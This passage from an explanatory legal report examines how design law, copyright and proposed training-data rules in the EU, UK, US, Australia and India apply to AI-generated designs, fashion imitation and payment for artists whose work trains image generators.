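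The main protection for human designers in the EU is that a disclosure doesn't count if specialists in the sector, working in the EU, could not reasonably have learned of it in the normal course of business. This exception is more likely to cover one picture among 60 million on a site that nobody visits than a picture on a popular furniture website. However, the EU's General Court held in a 2015 case about umbrellas that once an opponent has proved a disclosure, the owner of the design must show that these specialists could not have known of it. Better image search will make this harder to show, since a specialist with a good search tool can reasonably find much more.

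The picture also has to show the design, because an opponent could rely only on what a specialist can see in it. A specialist can't reliably tell from a front view what the back of a chair looks like, and generated furniture sometimes has a leg that isn't attached to anything.

The EU's 12-month grace period protects a design's novelty from disclosures by the designer and by third parties acting on information from her. If she posts a chair in March and an admirer uses that post to generate near-identical chairs in April, she can still register hers in May. A matching chair that a stranger generated independently in April would destroy her design's novelty. She may therefore have to prove that the generated chair came from hers to keep her registration, which is as difficult as proving copying in an infringement case.

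Whoever publishes the library might also claim unregistered rights in its contents, but the publisher would have to prove that a later designer copied from it.

The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office asked the public in April 2024 whether material that AI generates without human involvement should count against later patent applications. American law already counts a publication only if interested people could have found it with reasonable effort, which may exclude some huge and disorganised collections. No court in Europe or the United States appears to have decided whether a bulk release of generated designs destroys the novelty of later designs.

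### The British consultation and what followed

In its *Consultation on changes to the UK designs framework* (September 2025), the UK government found little evidence that anyone used the provisions on computer-generated designs, which were "legally untested", and preferred to remove them. Designs that people make with a computer's help would keep ordinary protection.

Its main reason was that protection might encourage companies to generate designs in large numbers, leaving human designers less room to make something new. This only partly supports removing protection. Companies would have less reason to generate designs in the hope of owning them, but a generated picture would still count as an earlier design once somebody had published it, so a company could still generate and publish designs to obstruct its competitors.

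The government also suggested asking applicants whether they had used AI. An optional question would produce incomplete data, while a compulsory one would need a penalty for false answers. The government also asked whether Britain should copy the EU's rule on files. Taylor Wessing's *Big changes to design and copyright law underway in the UK* (2025) highlights a more drastic possibility, abolishing the older unregistered design right. That would remove the only British right that already covers design documents, which also provides the longest automatic protection for a product's shape.

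The consultation also addressed the quality of the design register. Britain's Intellectual Property Office stopped checking whether designs were new in 2006. When it sampled registrations from November 2023 to April 2024, about 9% appeared to be for designs that already existed. Some businesses had used such registrations to get competitors' listings removed from online shops. Generative AI makes this abuse easier, because an applicant no longer has to find or draw the designs.

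In November 2026 the government set out reforms that include novelty checks by the Intellectual Property Office, access to the small claims court for registered designs, and the option of delaying publication for 30 months (Young, 2026, *Registered design disputes to get small claims court route for first time*). The government had originally preferred 18 months, partly because a longer delay increases the risk that a business will launch a product without knowing about a competitor's pending design. The 30-month period matches the EU's.

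Novelty checks could stop some people from registering AI-generated copies of existing products. They could also turn up generated pictures that count against a human designer's application, depending on which collections the examiners search. The small claims route would help illustrators and small furniture makers more directly, since many can't afford an ordinary lawsuit over one design.

Law360's *UK Ready For The Main Stage With Design Reform Plan* still describes the overhaul as proposed. Gowling WLG's *Your step by step guide to the UK's important design law consultation* had forecast a bill for late 2026 or early 2027. The provisions on computer-generated designs stay in force until Parliament changes the law.

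## How the rules apply to fashion

A single dress can involve copyright in its print, design rights in its cut and trade mark law on its label. Fashion companies now use AI at nearly every stage, from spotting trends to advertising the finished garment, and each stage raises different legal questions.

### From trend to garment

The first stage is usually trend analysis, in which software tracks what shoppers search for, click on and post, then predicts which colours, shapes or prints will sell. Nobody owns the fact that ruffled sleeves are selling well in Madrid, but downloading photographs to find this out raises the same copyright questions as downloading them for training.

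Designers can then use an image generator for ideas. Mango, a Spanish clothing chain, said in 2023 that an in-house generator called Inspire had helped its teams create more than 20 garments that had gone on sale. To make a dress from a picture, a factory also needs a sewing pattern, which gives the shape of each flat piece of cloth and how the pieces join. DressCode, a research system published in 2024, produces a sewing pattern from a written description. It predicts the pattern one element at a time, while a version of Stable Diffusion generates the fabric's appearance. If someone used such a system to reproduce a protected dress, the pattern file would fit the EU's new rule on design files much better than an ordinary picture would.

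Retailers also use AI to generate advertising. Zalando, a German online retailer, told Reuters in 2025 that it had used AI to make about 70% of its editorial campaign images in the last quarter of 2024, and that a job that used to take six to eight weeks now took three or four days.

### Why a print is easier to protect than a cut

American courts disagreed for decades about when a feature of a useful article is separate enough from the article's use for copyright to protect it, until the US Supreme Court decided *Star Athletica, L.L.C. v. Varsity Brands, Inc.* (2017). Varsity had registered copyright in cheerleading uniform designs made up of lines, chevrons and coloured shapes, and sued its competitor Star Athletica for copying them.

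Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Give Me Separability Supreme Court Holds Cheerleading Uniform Designs Copyrightable* quotes the Court's two-part test. People must be able to perceive the feature as a work of art separate from the article, and it must qualify for copyright as a picture or sculpture if they imagine it by itself or in another medium. Varsity's chevrons passed because someone could paint them on a canvas. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that the painting would just be a picture of a cheerleading uniform. The majority replied that a design covering the whole front of a guitar is still a picture if someone moves it to an album cover, even though it keeps the guitar's outline.

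The decision gave Varsity no control over the cut of its uniforms. The majority wrote that anyone could make a uniform of identical shape and dimensions without the decoration. The majority also did not decide whether the chevrons were original enough for copyright.

The illustrator's fox passes this test easily because she drew it before she put it on a dress. The cut of the dress fails because imagining it on its own still means imagining a dress.

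In *The Piracy Paradox* (2006), law professors Raustiala and Sprigman note that copyright protects a designer's sketch of a dress as a picture, but American law doesn't treat copying the finished dress as copying the sketch. They see this as a policy choice that Congress could reverse, as it did when it extended copyright to buildings.

European copyright can protect a garment's cut more readily, at least in principle. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025) summarises its judgment of 4 December 2025 in two furniture disputes, *Mio*, over Swedish dining tables, and *konektra*, over the Swiss metal shelving system USM Haller. The court held that a useful object needs no more originality than a painting does. It must reflect its author's personality through free and creative choices, and choices dictated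 by technical constraints don't count.

A designer still has a lot to prove. According to IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025), a court must identify the creative choices in the object's shape and can't presume that a free choice was a creative one. A dressmaker can choose to end a skirt at the knee or the calf, but so could anyone else. An unusual arrangement of familiar sleeves, seams and folds has a better chance of protection, because the CJEU accepted that a combination of existing shapes can be original.

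German courts have been cautious about granting copyright in useful objects. Grünecker's *CJEU clarifies rules for copyright protection for works of applied art* (2025) notes that the Federal Court of Justice had refused copyright for Birkenstock sandals before the European ruling. On 2 July 2026 the same court applied the new test to the USM Haller shelving and sent the case back to the appeal court, which had denied protection. Taylor Wessing's *Copyright after Mio and konektra* (2026) adds that where technical limits leave little room for creativity, copyright may in practice stop only exact copies. Dress designers could get broader protection than shelf makers, since a dress must fit a body but can otherwise take many shapes.

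In Britain, copyright can protect the shape of a dress only if the dress is a "work of artistic craftsmanship", a category that judges interpret narrowly. In 2024 a London court ruled that a wooden rowing machine didn't qualify, even though many people admired its looks. *Mio* and *konektra* were decided after Brexit, so they don't bind British courts.

### The suits against Shein

Independent artists' lawsuits against Shein, the online fast-fashion retailer, have mostly concerned pictures and prints, where copyright is strongest. Designers Krista Perry, Larissa Martinez and Jay Baron filed the best-known suit in California in July 2023, and others joined later. Bloomberg Law's *Shein Fails to Shed RICO Claims in Copyrighted Designs Suit* (2024) mentions floral fabric patterns among the works the plaintiffs said Shein had copied. Michigan Public's *Shein steals artists' designs, a federal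 racketeering lawsuit says* (2023) showed one of Martinez's designs beside a Shein product, so readers could judge the likeness themselves.

The designers' account of how Shein found their work was harder to check. The Fashion Law's *Court Refuses to Dismiss RICO Claim in Artists’ Lawsuit Against Shein* (2024) reports their allegations that a "secretive algorithm" identified new trends and that a complex network of companies made it hard to know whom to sue. They added a claim under RICO, a racketeering statute written for organised crime, which requires a pattern of criminal acts. *Fast Fashion Creating Even Faster Copies?*, a law journal's post on the case, quotes Shein as calling their claims "garden variety" copyright infringement.

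In *Perry v. Shein*, Judge Mark Scarsi of the US District Court for the Central District of California let the designers' racketeering claim proceed on 8 November 2024. He wrote that they had easily met a "low threshold" by pleading that Shein "purposefully created and employed an algorithm" to generate exact or close copies. He had to assume that their allegations were true, so the ruling is not a finding about Shein's software. He also declined to consider the outside documents the designers' lawyers had submitted, and said the fraud theory based on Shein's corporate structure seemed novel and might deserve scepticism.

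The designers' case against Shein ended before anyone had to prove how the algorithm worked. Eight designers reported a binding settlement in September 2025, and the judge dismissed the case, according to Mealey's *Designers, Shein Settle Claims Retailer Used AI To Misappropriate Works* (2025).

Another artist, Alan Giana, gave more detail in *Giana v. Shein Distrib. Corp. et al* (2024), a proposed class action filed in New York. He alleged that Shein's software searches the internet for popular works and sends copies straight to factories "with no human intermediary". But he also wrote that Shein's research teams gather material. He drew much of his support from press reports and expected Shein's records to confirm the rest. He also cited Shein's privacy policy to argue that the company can see what customers look at on other sites and then order identical products. Even if he is right,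 this shows only what Shein could do. The AI he described mainly finds pictures that people have already made, so his case has less to do with image generators than headlines about "AI theft" suggest.

Giana sued again in California in September 2025. *Shein Lawsuit Alleges E-Commerce Giant Uses AI to Steal, Sell Copyrighted Designs* (Gocher, 2025) describes his claim that Shein, which has blamed its suppliers for infringement, chooses the designs itself and must keep records of the works it copied. If such records exist, they would be much better evidence than anything made public so far. In January 2026 Shein asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the comparison with a criminal enterprise "fanciful and severely misguided". Law360's *Alan Giana v. Shein Distribution Corp. et al* listed no ruling by May 2026.

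An artist with an ordinary copyright claim doesn't need to prove any of this. A company that sells copies of a print infringes whether an employee or a program picked it. Evidence about the software matters when the seller says it created a similar print independently, or when the artist wants the higher damages for wilful infringement. It matters most in a class action, where thousands of artists need to show that Shein treated them all the same way.

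Established brands are suing Shein too. The owner of the Brandy Melville brand says Shein used its product photographs to sell lookalike clothes. On 28 April 2026 a judge dismissed the owner's trade mark and unfair competition claims but let its copyright claims continue, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Trims Brandy Melville Case Against Shein but Keeps Platform Liability Claims* (2026). The article describes a test for contributory infringement that the Supreme Court had replaced in *Cox* a month earlier, so the owner may do better with its direct and vicarious claims.

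### One dress, four imitations

Suppose the illustrator launched her fox dress in the United States, the EU and Britain two years ago and never registered its design. It is now too late to register it in any of the three. A retailer uses an image generator to design a dress, has it made and sells it. The table assumes that the illustrator can prove copying.

| What the new dress shares with hers | United States | EU | UK |
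|---|---|---|---|
| The same print | Infringes copyright | Infringes copyright and probably her unregistered design | Infringes copyright and probably her supplementary unregistered design |
| A similar print | Infringes if the protected parts are substantially similar | Infringes copyright if her creative elements are recognisable | Infringes copyright if it takes a substantial part |
| The same cut | Probably lawful | Infringes her unregistered design if the cut has individual character; copyright is possible for an unusual cut | Infringes an unregistered design right if the cut qualifies |
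| The same general look | Lawful | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |

With the same print, the retailer has little to argue, even if its buyer had never seen her drawing.

A similar print might show the fox with the torn ear walking the other way, among umbrellas. In a comparable American case in 1995, a federal appeals court in New York ruled for a maker of children's sweaters decorated with leaves and squirrels, because a competitor had copied its combination of shapes, colours and arrangement. In 2000 Britain's highest court ruled for a textile company whose rival had copied its pattern of flowers scattered over stripes, though the two patterns differed in detail.

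The EU copyright test makes it harder for the retailer to avoid infringement by placing a copied fox in a busy pattern. Under *Mio* and *konektra*, the illustrator has to show that the new print recognisably reproduces the creative elements of hers, such as the fox's particular face and pose. Whether the two prints make the same overall impression doesn't matter for copyright, but it decides her claim over the unregistered design. A retailer could therefore infringe her copyright but not her design right by keeping the fox and changing everything around it.

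Countries differ most in how they treat the cut. In the United States, trade dress is hard to claim for product designs because of a 2000 Supreme Court ruling about clothes. Walmart had sent a supplier photographs of another company's children's outfits, and the supplier copied 16 of them with small changes. The Court sided with Walmart, and very few dresses are well enough known to meet the test it set. A retailer that now gives those photographs to an image generator would be in much the same position. Only a design patent would have helped the illustrator, and she had one year from the launch to apply for it.

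In the EU the illustrator still has a year of unregistered protection. The fashion company Karen Millen relied on this kind of protection when it sued an Irish chain, Dunnes Stores, which admitted copying a striped shirt and a knitted top. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that Dunnes couldn't challenge the designs by combining features from several older garments, and that Karen Millen only had to indicate what gave its designs individual character. If the illustrator's dress is an ordinary shift dress, though, she has no design right to enforce. Copyright would last decades longer, but she would have to point to creative choices in the cut itself, not in the fox.

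British designers could once use the copyright in a sketch to stop others copying the garment made from it. Raustiala and Sprigman cite a 1980 High Court decision that a company infringed the copyright in a design drawing by copying the finished garment. Parliament largely ended this protection in 1988 and created the older unregistered design right instead. That right could protect the cut of her dress for about eight more years, provided she qualifies for it and the cut isn't commonplace among dresses.

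The fourth dress shares only a loose shape, muted colours and some woodland animals with hers. Nobody owns that combination, and asking a generator for "a dress like hers" doesn't infringe her rights if the result takes nothing more specific. In an American dispute about online posts, an influencer sued a rival for copying her "neutral, beige and cream aesthetic", along with her poses and outfits. She later dropped the case without receiving any payment, according to ABA Journal's *Influencer who sued rival for alleged copycat styling and 'aesthetic'*. EU and British design law is slightly riskier for the retailer because it compares the overall impressions of the two dresses, though it doesn't protect a mood they share.

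### Whether copying helps designers

American law lets anyone copy the cut of most clothes, yet the American fashion industry has kept growing. Raustiala and Sprigman argue that copying is part of the reason, through what they call "induced obsolescence". People buy fashionable clothes partly for status, so a design loses its appeal once everyone has it. Raustiala and Sprigman quote the designer Miuccia Prada: "We let others copy us. And when they do, we drop it." Cheap copies spread a design faster, so fashionable customers return to the shops sooner.

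Their second mechanism is "anchoring". When many companies copy the same few ideas, shoppers can tell what is in style and feel safer buying it. In spring 2005, for example, dozens or perhaps hundreds of versions of the tiered "bohemian" skirt appeared at once.

The professors also compared the United States with Europe, where design protection is much stronger, and saw widespread copying in both. In June 2006 they found only 39 dresses and 24 skirts on the British design register. That low count is weaker evidence than it seems, because European designers get three years of protection without registering, which is longer than most dresses stay in fashion. The professors could answer that they also found very few lawsuits, though many small designers can't afford to sue.

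Raustiala and Sprigman (2021), in *Faster Fashion*, list several critics of their theory. Some argue that copying hurts independent and mid-priced designers most, and others argue that it keeps young designers from making a name for themselves. One critic objects that the theory doesn't separate close copies from new interpretations of a trend. This objection seems right, because a trend needs many related dresses, but none of them have to be identical.

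The professors had accepted from the start that copying can harm particular designers. But they argued that a company that sets the trend one season may follow it the next, so it can't know in advance whether a ban on copying would help it.

AI weakens this answer more than it weakens the rest of the theory. Copying was already fast in 1916, when an observer complained that copies of dresses appeared within 48 hours. But an illustrator who sells one dress and a retailer that adds thousands of products a day don't take turns copying each other. If software can find her dress as soon as it becomes popular and a generator can vary it cheaply, she may be copied before she has earned anything from being first. The effect on anchoring is harder to predict. Generators trained on similar pictures might push designers towards the same few looks, or they might produce so many variations that shoppers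 can't see a trend.

The theory has little bearing on most of the artists' claims against Shein, because its authors distinguished textile patterns from garment designs.

### The American fashion bills

Designers have tried to stop copying through both industry rules and legislation. In the 1930s, an industry group called the Fashion Originators' Guild registered dress designs and punished shops that sold copies, until the Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that this broke competition law. Between 2006 and 2012, members of Congress introduced seven bills to protect fashion designs, but none became law.

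The 2006 bill would have protected clothing designs for three years by extending a special statute that covers boat hulls. Sprigman submitted *The Piracy Paradox* to the House subcommittee considering the bill. He and Raustiala expected the bill to produce more lawsuits but little extra creativity, and warned that large companies could use threatening letters to suppress competition.

To address such concerns, the bills from 2010 on covered only copies "substantially identical" to the original and exempted independent creation. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions in 2010 and 2012, but neither became law. Raustiala and Sprigman think the bills failed mainly because the industry has done well without protection. That is a fair point about the industry as a whole, but an independent designer can lose sales even when the industry's total sales are growing.

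A law like the 2010 bill would have given the illustrator a claim against a near-exact copy of her cut, if the cut was new enough to qualify. It would have been less useful against a retailer that could use an image generator to make small changes until the dress was no longer substantially identical. No successor to these bills appears to be before Congress as of early December 2026.

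## Proposals for permission, disclosure and payment

Legislators in several countries are now working on laws about AI training. Their proposals concern whether a developer needs permission to copy a picture, whether it must disclose which pictures it copied, and whether it must pay. A law can require any of these without the others. For example, it could let developers copy any picture as long as they pay, or let them copy freely but require them to publish a list of the pictures they used.

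### Opt-in and opt-out

An opt-in rule, the reverse of the EU's opt-out, would let developers copy only the pictures whose owners have agreed. Most owners will do nothing, so the default determines what happens to most pictures. If an illustrator has never heard of data mining, developers can train on her drawings under opt-out but not under opt-in.

The British government wanted an opt-out rule and then backed away from it. Its consultation, which ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, offered four options: leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, allow data mining broadly, or allow it with an opt-out and some transparency. Ministers preferred the last option, but most of the 11,520 responses rejected it, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Creators thought an opt-out would be impractical. Some AI companies and researchers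 objected because other countries would still give developers more freedom.

A progress statement in December 2025 reported that 3% of online respondents supported the government's preferred option, while 88% wanted licensing to be compulsory. These figures don't measure public opinion, because many respondents submitted template answers written by campaigners.

Meanwhile, the House of Lords had tried several times to add a transparency duty to a data bill. The government resisted, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025 without one. The Act didn't change copyright law, but, as Wilkins (2026) explains in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, it gave ministers nine months to publish a report on the subject.

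In that report, published on 18 March 2026, the government said it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. It promised not to reform copyright until it was confident of the results. Britain still has an opt-in rule for commercial training, largely because the government has not chosen an alternative. In a House of Commons letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (2026), Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the committee on culture and media, asked which minister was now responsible for the policy.

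In October 2025 the Australian Attorney-General's Department ruled out a text and data mining exception because it would let developers use Australian work "for free and without permission". AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) reported in July that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had promised artists control over any use of their work in AI.

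Two months later a senator tabled confidential consultation papers that are hard to reconcile with that promise. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two plans. Under one, a developer that had made deals with enough companies that own rights could train on any unprotected Australian material. Under the other, it would make deals with collecting societies, which could also license the work of people who had never joined. Under both, creators who wanted to refuse would have to "digitally protect" their work. The opposition's Michaelia Cash called this a mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". Her description is mostly fair, although developers would have to pay somebody first. The government is still consulting and expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027, according to Bansal's *AI is learning from creators’ work* (2026).

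Supporters of opt-outs argue that a developer can't ask the owners of two billion pictures for permission, and that countries that require it will lose investment. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary reportedly said the company wasn't ready to discuss training its models in Australia until it could get past the copyright barriers. Dean Ormston, who runs the Australian music collecting society APRA AMCOS, replied that money offered on the condition that a country rewrite its property law isn't investment.

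British evidence does little to support either an opt-out or an opt-in rule. The government was unsure whether reform would attract significant AI investment, and it expects most training to happen wherever the law is most permissive. A British opt-out rule might attract little investment because it would still be stricter than Singapore's copyright exception, and an opt-in rule wouldn't stop developers from training in Singapore.

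Opponents also have a treaty argument. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members include illustrators and photographers, told Albanese on 2 November that his government's plans would break Australia's international obligations. The Berne Convention forbids its members to make the enjoyment or exercise of copyright depend on formalities. An opt-out looks like a formality, because owners who don't opt out lose the power to refuse. Defenders can answer that these owners keep their copyright against everyone except data miners, and that no court has struck down the EU's opt-out rule, which dates from 2019.

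### Whether signals and cloaks work

An opt-out protects creators only if they have effective tools for refusing. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders wrote in a joint letter to Albanese that European experience shows opt-outs don't work. They have an interest in that conclusion, but independent research supports part of it. Enze Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024). The artists wanted tools like robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers to stay away, but more than half had never heard of it, and many used hosting services that didn't let them edit it. Services that block crawlers' connections gave better protection, but few sites used them.

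European institutions are trying to fix the opt-out system. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) says that companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models have promised to use crawlers that follow robots.txt. But the resolution it answers, the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), calls current opt-outs "often impractical" and notes that not every company has signed the code.

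The Commission was also finishing a study of a central registry that would identify works by the picture itself instead of the website it appears on. Software would compute a "fingerprint" from the way a picture looks, and developers would check the pictures they had collected against the registered fingerprints. Unlike robots.txt, this could also cover a shop's repost of the illustrator's fox, though it might miss a photograph of a customer wearing the fox dress. The Commission says it wants to avoid circumventing the Berne Convention, which suggests that it takes the argument about formalities seriously.

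Some artists don't want to rely on a developer's cooperation. Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, changes a picture slightly before the artist posts it. People barely notice the change, but a model that trains on the picture should learn the wrong style. Shawn Shan and colleagues, who built the program, asked artists to judge how well it worked. *Glaze* (2023) reports that it disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% when the team tried countermeasures against it.

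Later tests found the protection weaker. Robert Hönig and colleagues, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), had people compare imitations made from protected and unprotected pictures, and concluded that imitators could get past every tool tested, including Glaze, with little effort or expertise. In *LightShed* (2025), Hanna Foerster and colleagues detected pictures treated with Nightshade, a related program, with 99.98% accuracy and could largely undo the protection.

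Updates to Glaze can't strengthen the protection on pictures that imitators have already downloaded, and Glaze does nothing for drawings that were online before the artist used it. It still deters some casual imitators, and an illustrator who uses it loses only some time and a little image quality. But legislators shouldn't rely on it. If Australia required people to "digitally protect" their drawings and treated every unprotected drawing as available, creators would depend on tools that a determined company could defeat.

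### What developers have to disclose

A right to refuse is hard to enforce if an illustrator can't find out who copied her drawings. Transparency has broader support than any permission rule. Even the technology companies that answered the British consultation accepted it in principle. They wanted high-level, industry-led commitments, while creators wanted a legal duty.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training content. Under Commission guidelines, these duties cover an image generator if training it took more than 10²³ basic calculations. They also apply to models whose weights are released freely. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to comply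 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

The summary must name the large public datasets and the crawlers a developer used, say when it collected the material, and list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much material came from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A website with 300 drawings will probably not appear, though a big art-sharing site might. The illustrator would then know that the developer had taken pictures from that site, but not whether it had taken hers. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer owners' questions about particular domains.

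Fine-tuning leaves a larger gap. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. A competitor who trains an existing generator further on the illustrator's 300 drawings uses a tiny fraction of that, and so does not have to publish anything about the training data that matters most to her.

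California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, does better on that point, because its definition of a developer includes people who substantially modify a system, by fine-tuning for example, and offer it to the public. They must post a description of their training data on their websites, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- roughly how many items the datasets contain, and of what types;
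- whether they include material under copyright;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them.

The statute still requires only a "high-level summary", so a developer can comply by saying that its data includes copyrighted pictures without naming any of them. The statute sets no penalty of its own. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets.

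The TRAIN Act, a bill before the US Congress, would help copyright owners find out whether a developer trained AI on their work. An owner who believes in good faith that this happened could ask a court clerk to issue a subpoena for records identifying the works the developer used, without first filing a lawsuit. Senators introduced the current version in July 2025, and it doesn't appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

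The European Parliament has made the most extensive demands, in a resolution calling for companies to provide an itemised list of every protected work they use. The duty would also cover fine-tuning and companies that only run a model someone else trained. The EU's intellectual property office would tell owners when their works were listed. The resolution isn't legislation, and the Commission has promised only to "explore the need" for further mechanisms.

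Developers object that such a list would be impossibly long and expose trade secrets. LAION published billions of links, so a list of where pictures came from is feasible. Finding out who owns each picture is much harder, but an illustrator who can search the list for her own website doesn't need the developer to do that. For pictures, trade secrecy is the more serious objection, because the choice of data can give a company an advantage. Parliament answers that the mere identity of other people's works isn't a trade secret under EU law. A subpoena like the one in the TRAIN Act would reveal less to competitors than a public list.

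LAION's experience also shows why few companies will publish detailed lists voluntarily. Its openness let photographers find their pictures, and one of them sued it, while companies that kept their datasets private were harder to sue. Compulsory disclosure would remove that advantage, but Britain has not adopted it. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* collected more than 10,000 signatures for a statutory duty of disclosure, and the government replied on 27 August 2026 that it would look at best practice.

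### Presuming that a developer used a work

A developer might disclose nothing and accept the penalty, or say that it kept no records. Several proposals would therefore make courts assume that the developer used the claimant's work unless it shows otherwise. Under the TRAIN Act, courts would assume this if the developer failed to obey the subpoena. The European Parliament would apply the assumption to any company that isn't fully transparent, and would make a company that loses in court pay the owner's reasonable legal costs. Under a bill that French senators introduced in December 2025, a sign that makes the use plausible, such as the content of an output, would be enough, even without a request or a breach.

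The illustrator would gain most from the French version. The second user's near copy of her drawing is the kind of sign it describes, so she could offer that picture as evidence, and the company would have to disclose its records to refute her.

The objection to presuming that a developer trained on an illustrator's work is that people would sue over works the developer never used, and that it is unfair to make the developer prove a negative. The first concern has some force, since a generator can produce a fox in a raincoat without having been trained on a particular illustrator's version. But the developer can search its own dataset and the illustrator can't, and a company that kept proper records could answer many claims cheaply. The presumption would be harsher on a small firm that built on somebody else's model and never had the data, so legislators might do better to apply it to whoever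 trained the model.

Even a strong presumption that the developer copied the drawing doesn't make the copying unlawful. An American developer could still plead fair use, and a European one could rely on the text and data mining exception if the artist had not opted out. Disclosure and presumptions help the artist most in a country where unlicensed training is illegal or where the law entitles her to payment for it.

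### Voluntary and collective licences

Most large rights holders want the law to leave payment to negotiation. The British government has agreed for now and proposes not to intervene in the licensing market. APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* argues that licences would give AI companies the certainty they want.

Voluntary deals suit picture agencies well. Shutterstock licenses its library to AI developers and shares some of the income with its photographers and illustrators. ARIA (2025), which represents Australian record companies, welcomed a finding by the country's Productivity Commission, an official advisory body, that such licensing is cheaper to arrange where owners "hold rights to large amounts of content and are easy to identify". But an illustrator with 300 drawings and no agent meets neither condition, and a developer would spend more on contacting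 her than her drawings are worth to it.

Rights holders also disagree about how well the market for AI licences works. In its letter, the News/Media Alliance describes a fast-growing trade that it says new laws would destroy. APRA AMCOS complains that no major AI platform has asked for a licence in Australia in four years. Both can be right, since developers can buy licences in one country and train on unlicensed work in another. Australian illustrators can therefore go unpaid even while the market grows overseas.

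Collective licensing could include individual artists. A society signs up thousands of them, negotiates one price and divides the money, as societies already do for photocopying. But the licence covers only members' work, and developers want one that covers everybody's. Extended collective licensing, which the Nordic countries pioneered, lets a representative society license non-members' work too, unless they opt out. One of the leaked Australian plans would do this.

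Extended licensing revives the argument over defaults because it covers non-members, who have granted nothing and may never learn that a society is holding money for them. Spain's government proposed an extended licence for AI training in late 2024 and withdrew it in January 2025, after creators objected. Supporters could reply that a negotiated fee is better for an illustrator than a free exception, under which she gets nothing. That is true, but it will not persuade someone who wanted to refuse.

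Bansal identifies the same conflict in Australia. On 20 November 2026 a law firm began investigating a class action against AI developers, which would argue that they needed consent. Four days later a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to be paid, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. A payment scheme, however, assumes that developers can train their models once they have paid. The committee didn't explain how payment would work, and Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes that none of its recommendations is law. According to Bansal, the recommendation covers only companies that train large language models in Australia. Read literally, it would leave out pure image generators and models trained abroad.

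### India's compulsory licence, and levies

The fullest plan for paying copyright owners without requiring their permission is a working paper that a committee of India's industry department released on 8 December 2025. According to Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025), developers would get a blanket licence to train on every copyrighted work they can lawfully access, and owners could not opt out. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue to a new central body, and owners would have to register their works with it to be paid.

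According to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), the committee rejected both the free mining exception that technology companies favour and the voluntary licensing that creators favour. Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025) reported that a developer would owe nothing until it launched a product commercially. This would help start-ups and researchers. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* adds that the duty to pay would also apply to earlier training. The plan was open for comments in December 2025 and does not appear to have become law since.

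The royalty depends on revenue, not proof of copying, so the illustrator wouldn't need to find her drawings in a dataset. A developer couldn't easily avoid the royalty by training in Singapore either, if the law charged it on what the developer earns. But the illustrator would lose the right to refuse, and officials would decide what her work is worth. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* objects that the committee created new rights without analysing the corresponding duties and liabilities. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented because it preferred an exception for text and data mining.

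A levy would compensate authors without requiring a licence. Many European countries already add a small charge to the price of phones and blank discs, because people use them to copy music and films at home, and collecting societies share out the money. In 2023 the law professor Martin Senftleben proposed a similar levy for generative AI. Companies whose systems produce substitutes for human work would pay a lump sum, and collecting societies would distribute it to authors. He would charge for outputs rather than training, partly so that European developers would not face a cost that foreign ones avoid.

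A levy suits the complaint that machines take work away from artists, because it would apply even when training was lawful and no output copied anything. It suits the complaint about copying less well, because a company that had licensed every picture in its dataset would pay again unless it got a discount, and money might go to artists whose work no model ever used. The levy remains an academic proposal.

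In March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution that called current law insufficient and asked for an additional legal framework for licensing. The vote was 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions. Parliament wants voluntary licences, which owners can refuse to grant, and it rejected a global licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee. It also insisted that signing a licence now does not make up for a company's past unauthorised use. The Commission replied that it would explore measures to make licensing easier while it reviews the 2019 directive.

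### Dividing a fund among illustrators

The Digital Creators Coalition warned Albanese that creators would receive a "miniscule fraction" of what their work is worth. To test that claim, suppose an image generator earns $300 million a year, as Midjourney reportedly did in 2024, and a law takes 5% of that for a $15 million fund. Suppose also that the developer trained on 2.3 billion pictures, the number with English captions in LAION-5B, and that one illustrator made 300 of them.

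If every picture earns the same amount, her share for the year is

300 × $15,000,000 ÷ 2,300,000,000 ≈ $1.96

The collecting society would spend more than that to send her the money. Taking a bigger share from the developer wouldn't help much, because she would get $39 even if the fund took every dollar the developer earned.

How the money is divided matters far more. Suppose the scheme pays only people who register, as in India's plan, and 200,000 creators register 46 million pictures, or 2% of the total. The other figures in the table are also assumptions.

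| How the society divides the $15 million | Her position | Her payment |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among all pictures in the training set | 300 of 2.3 billion | About $2 |
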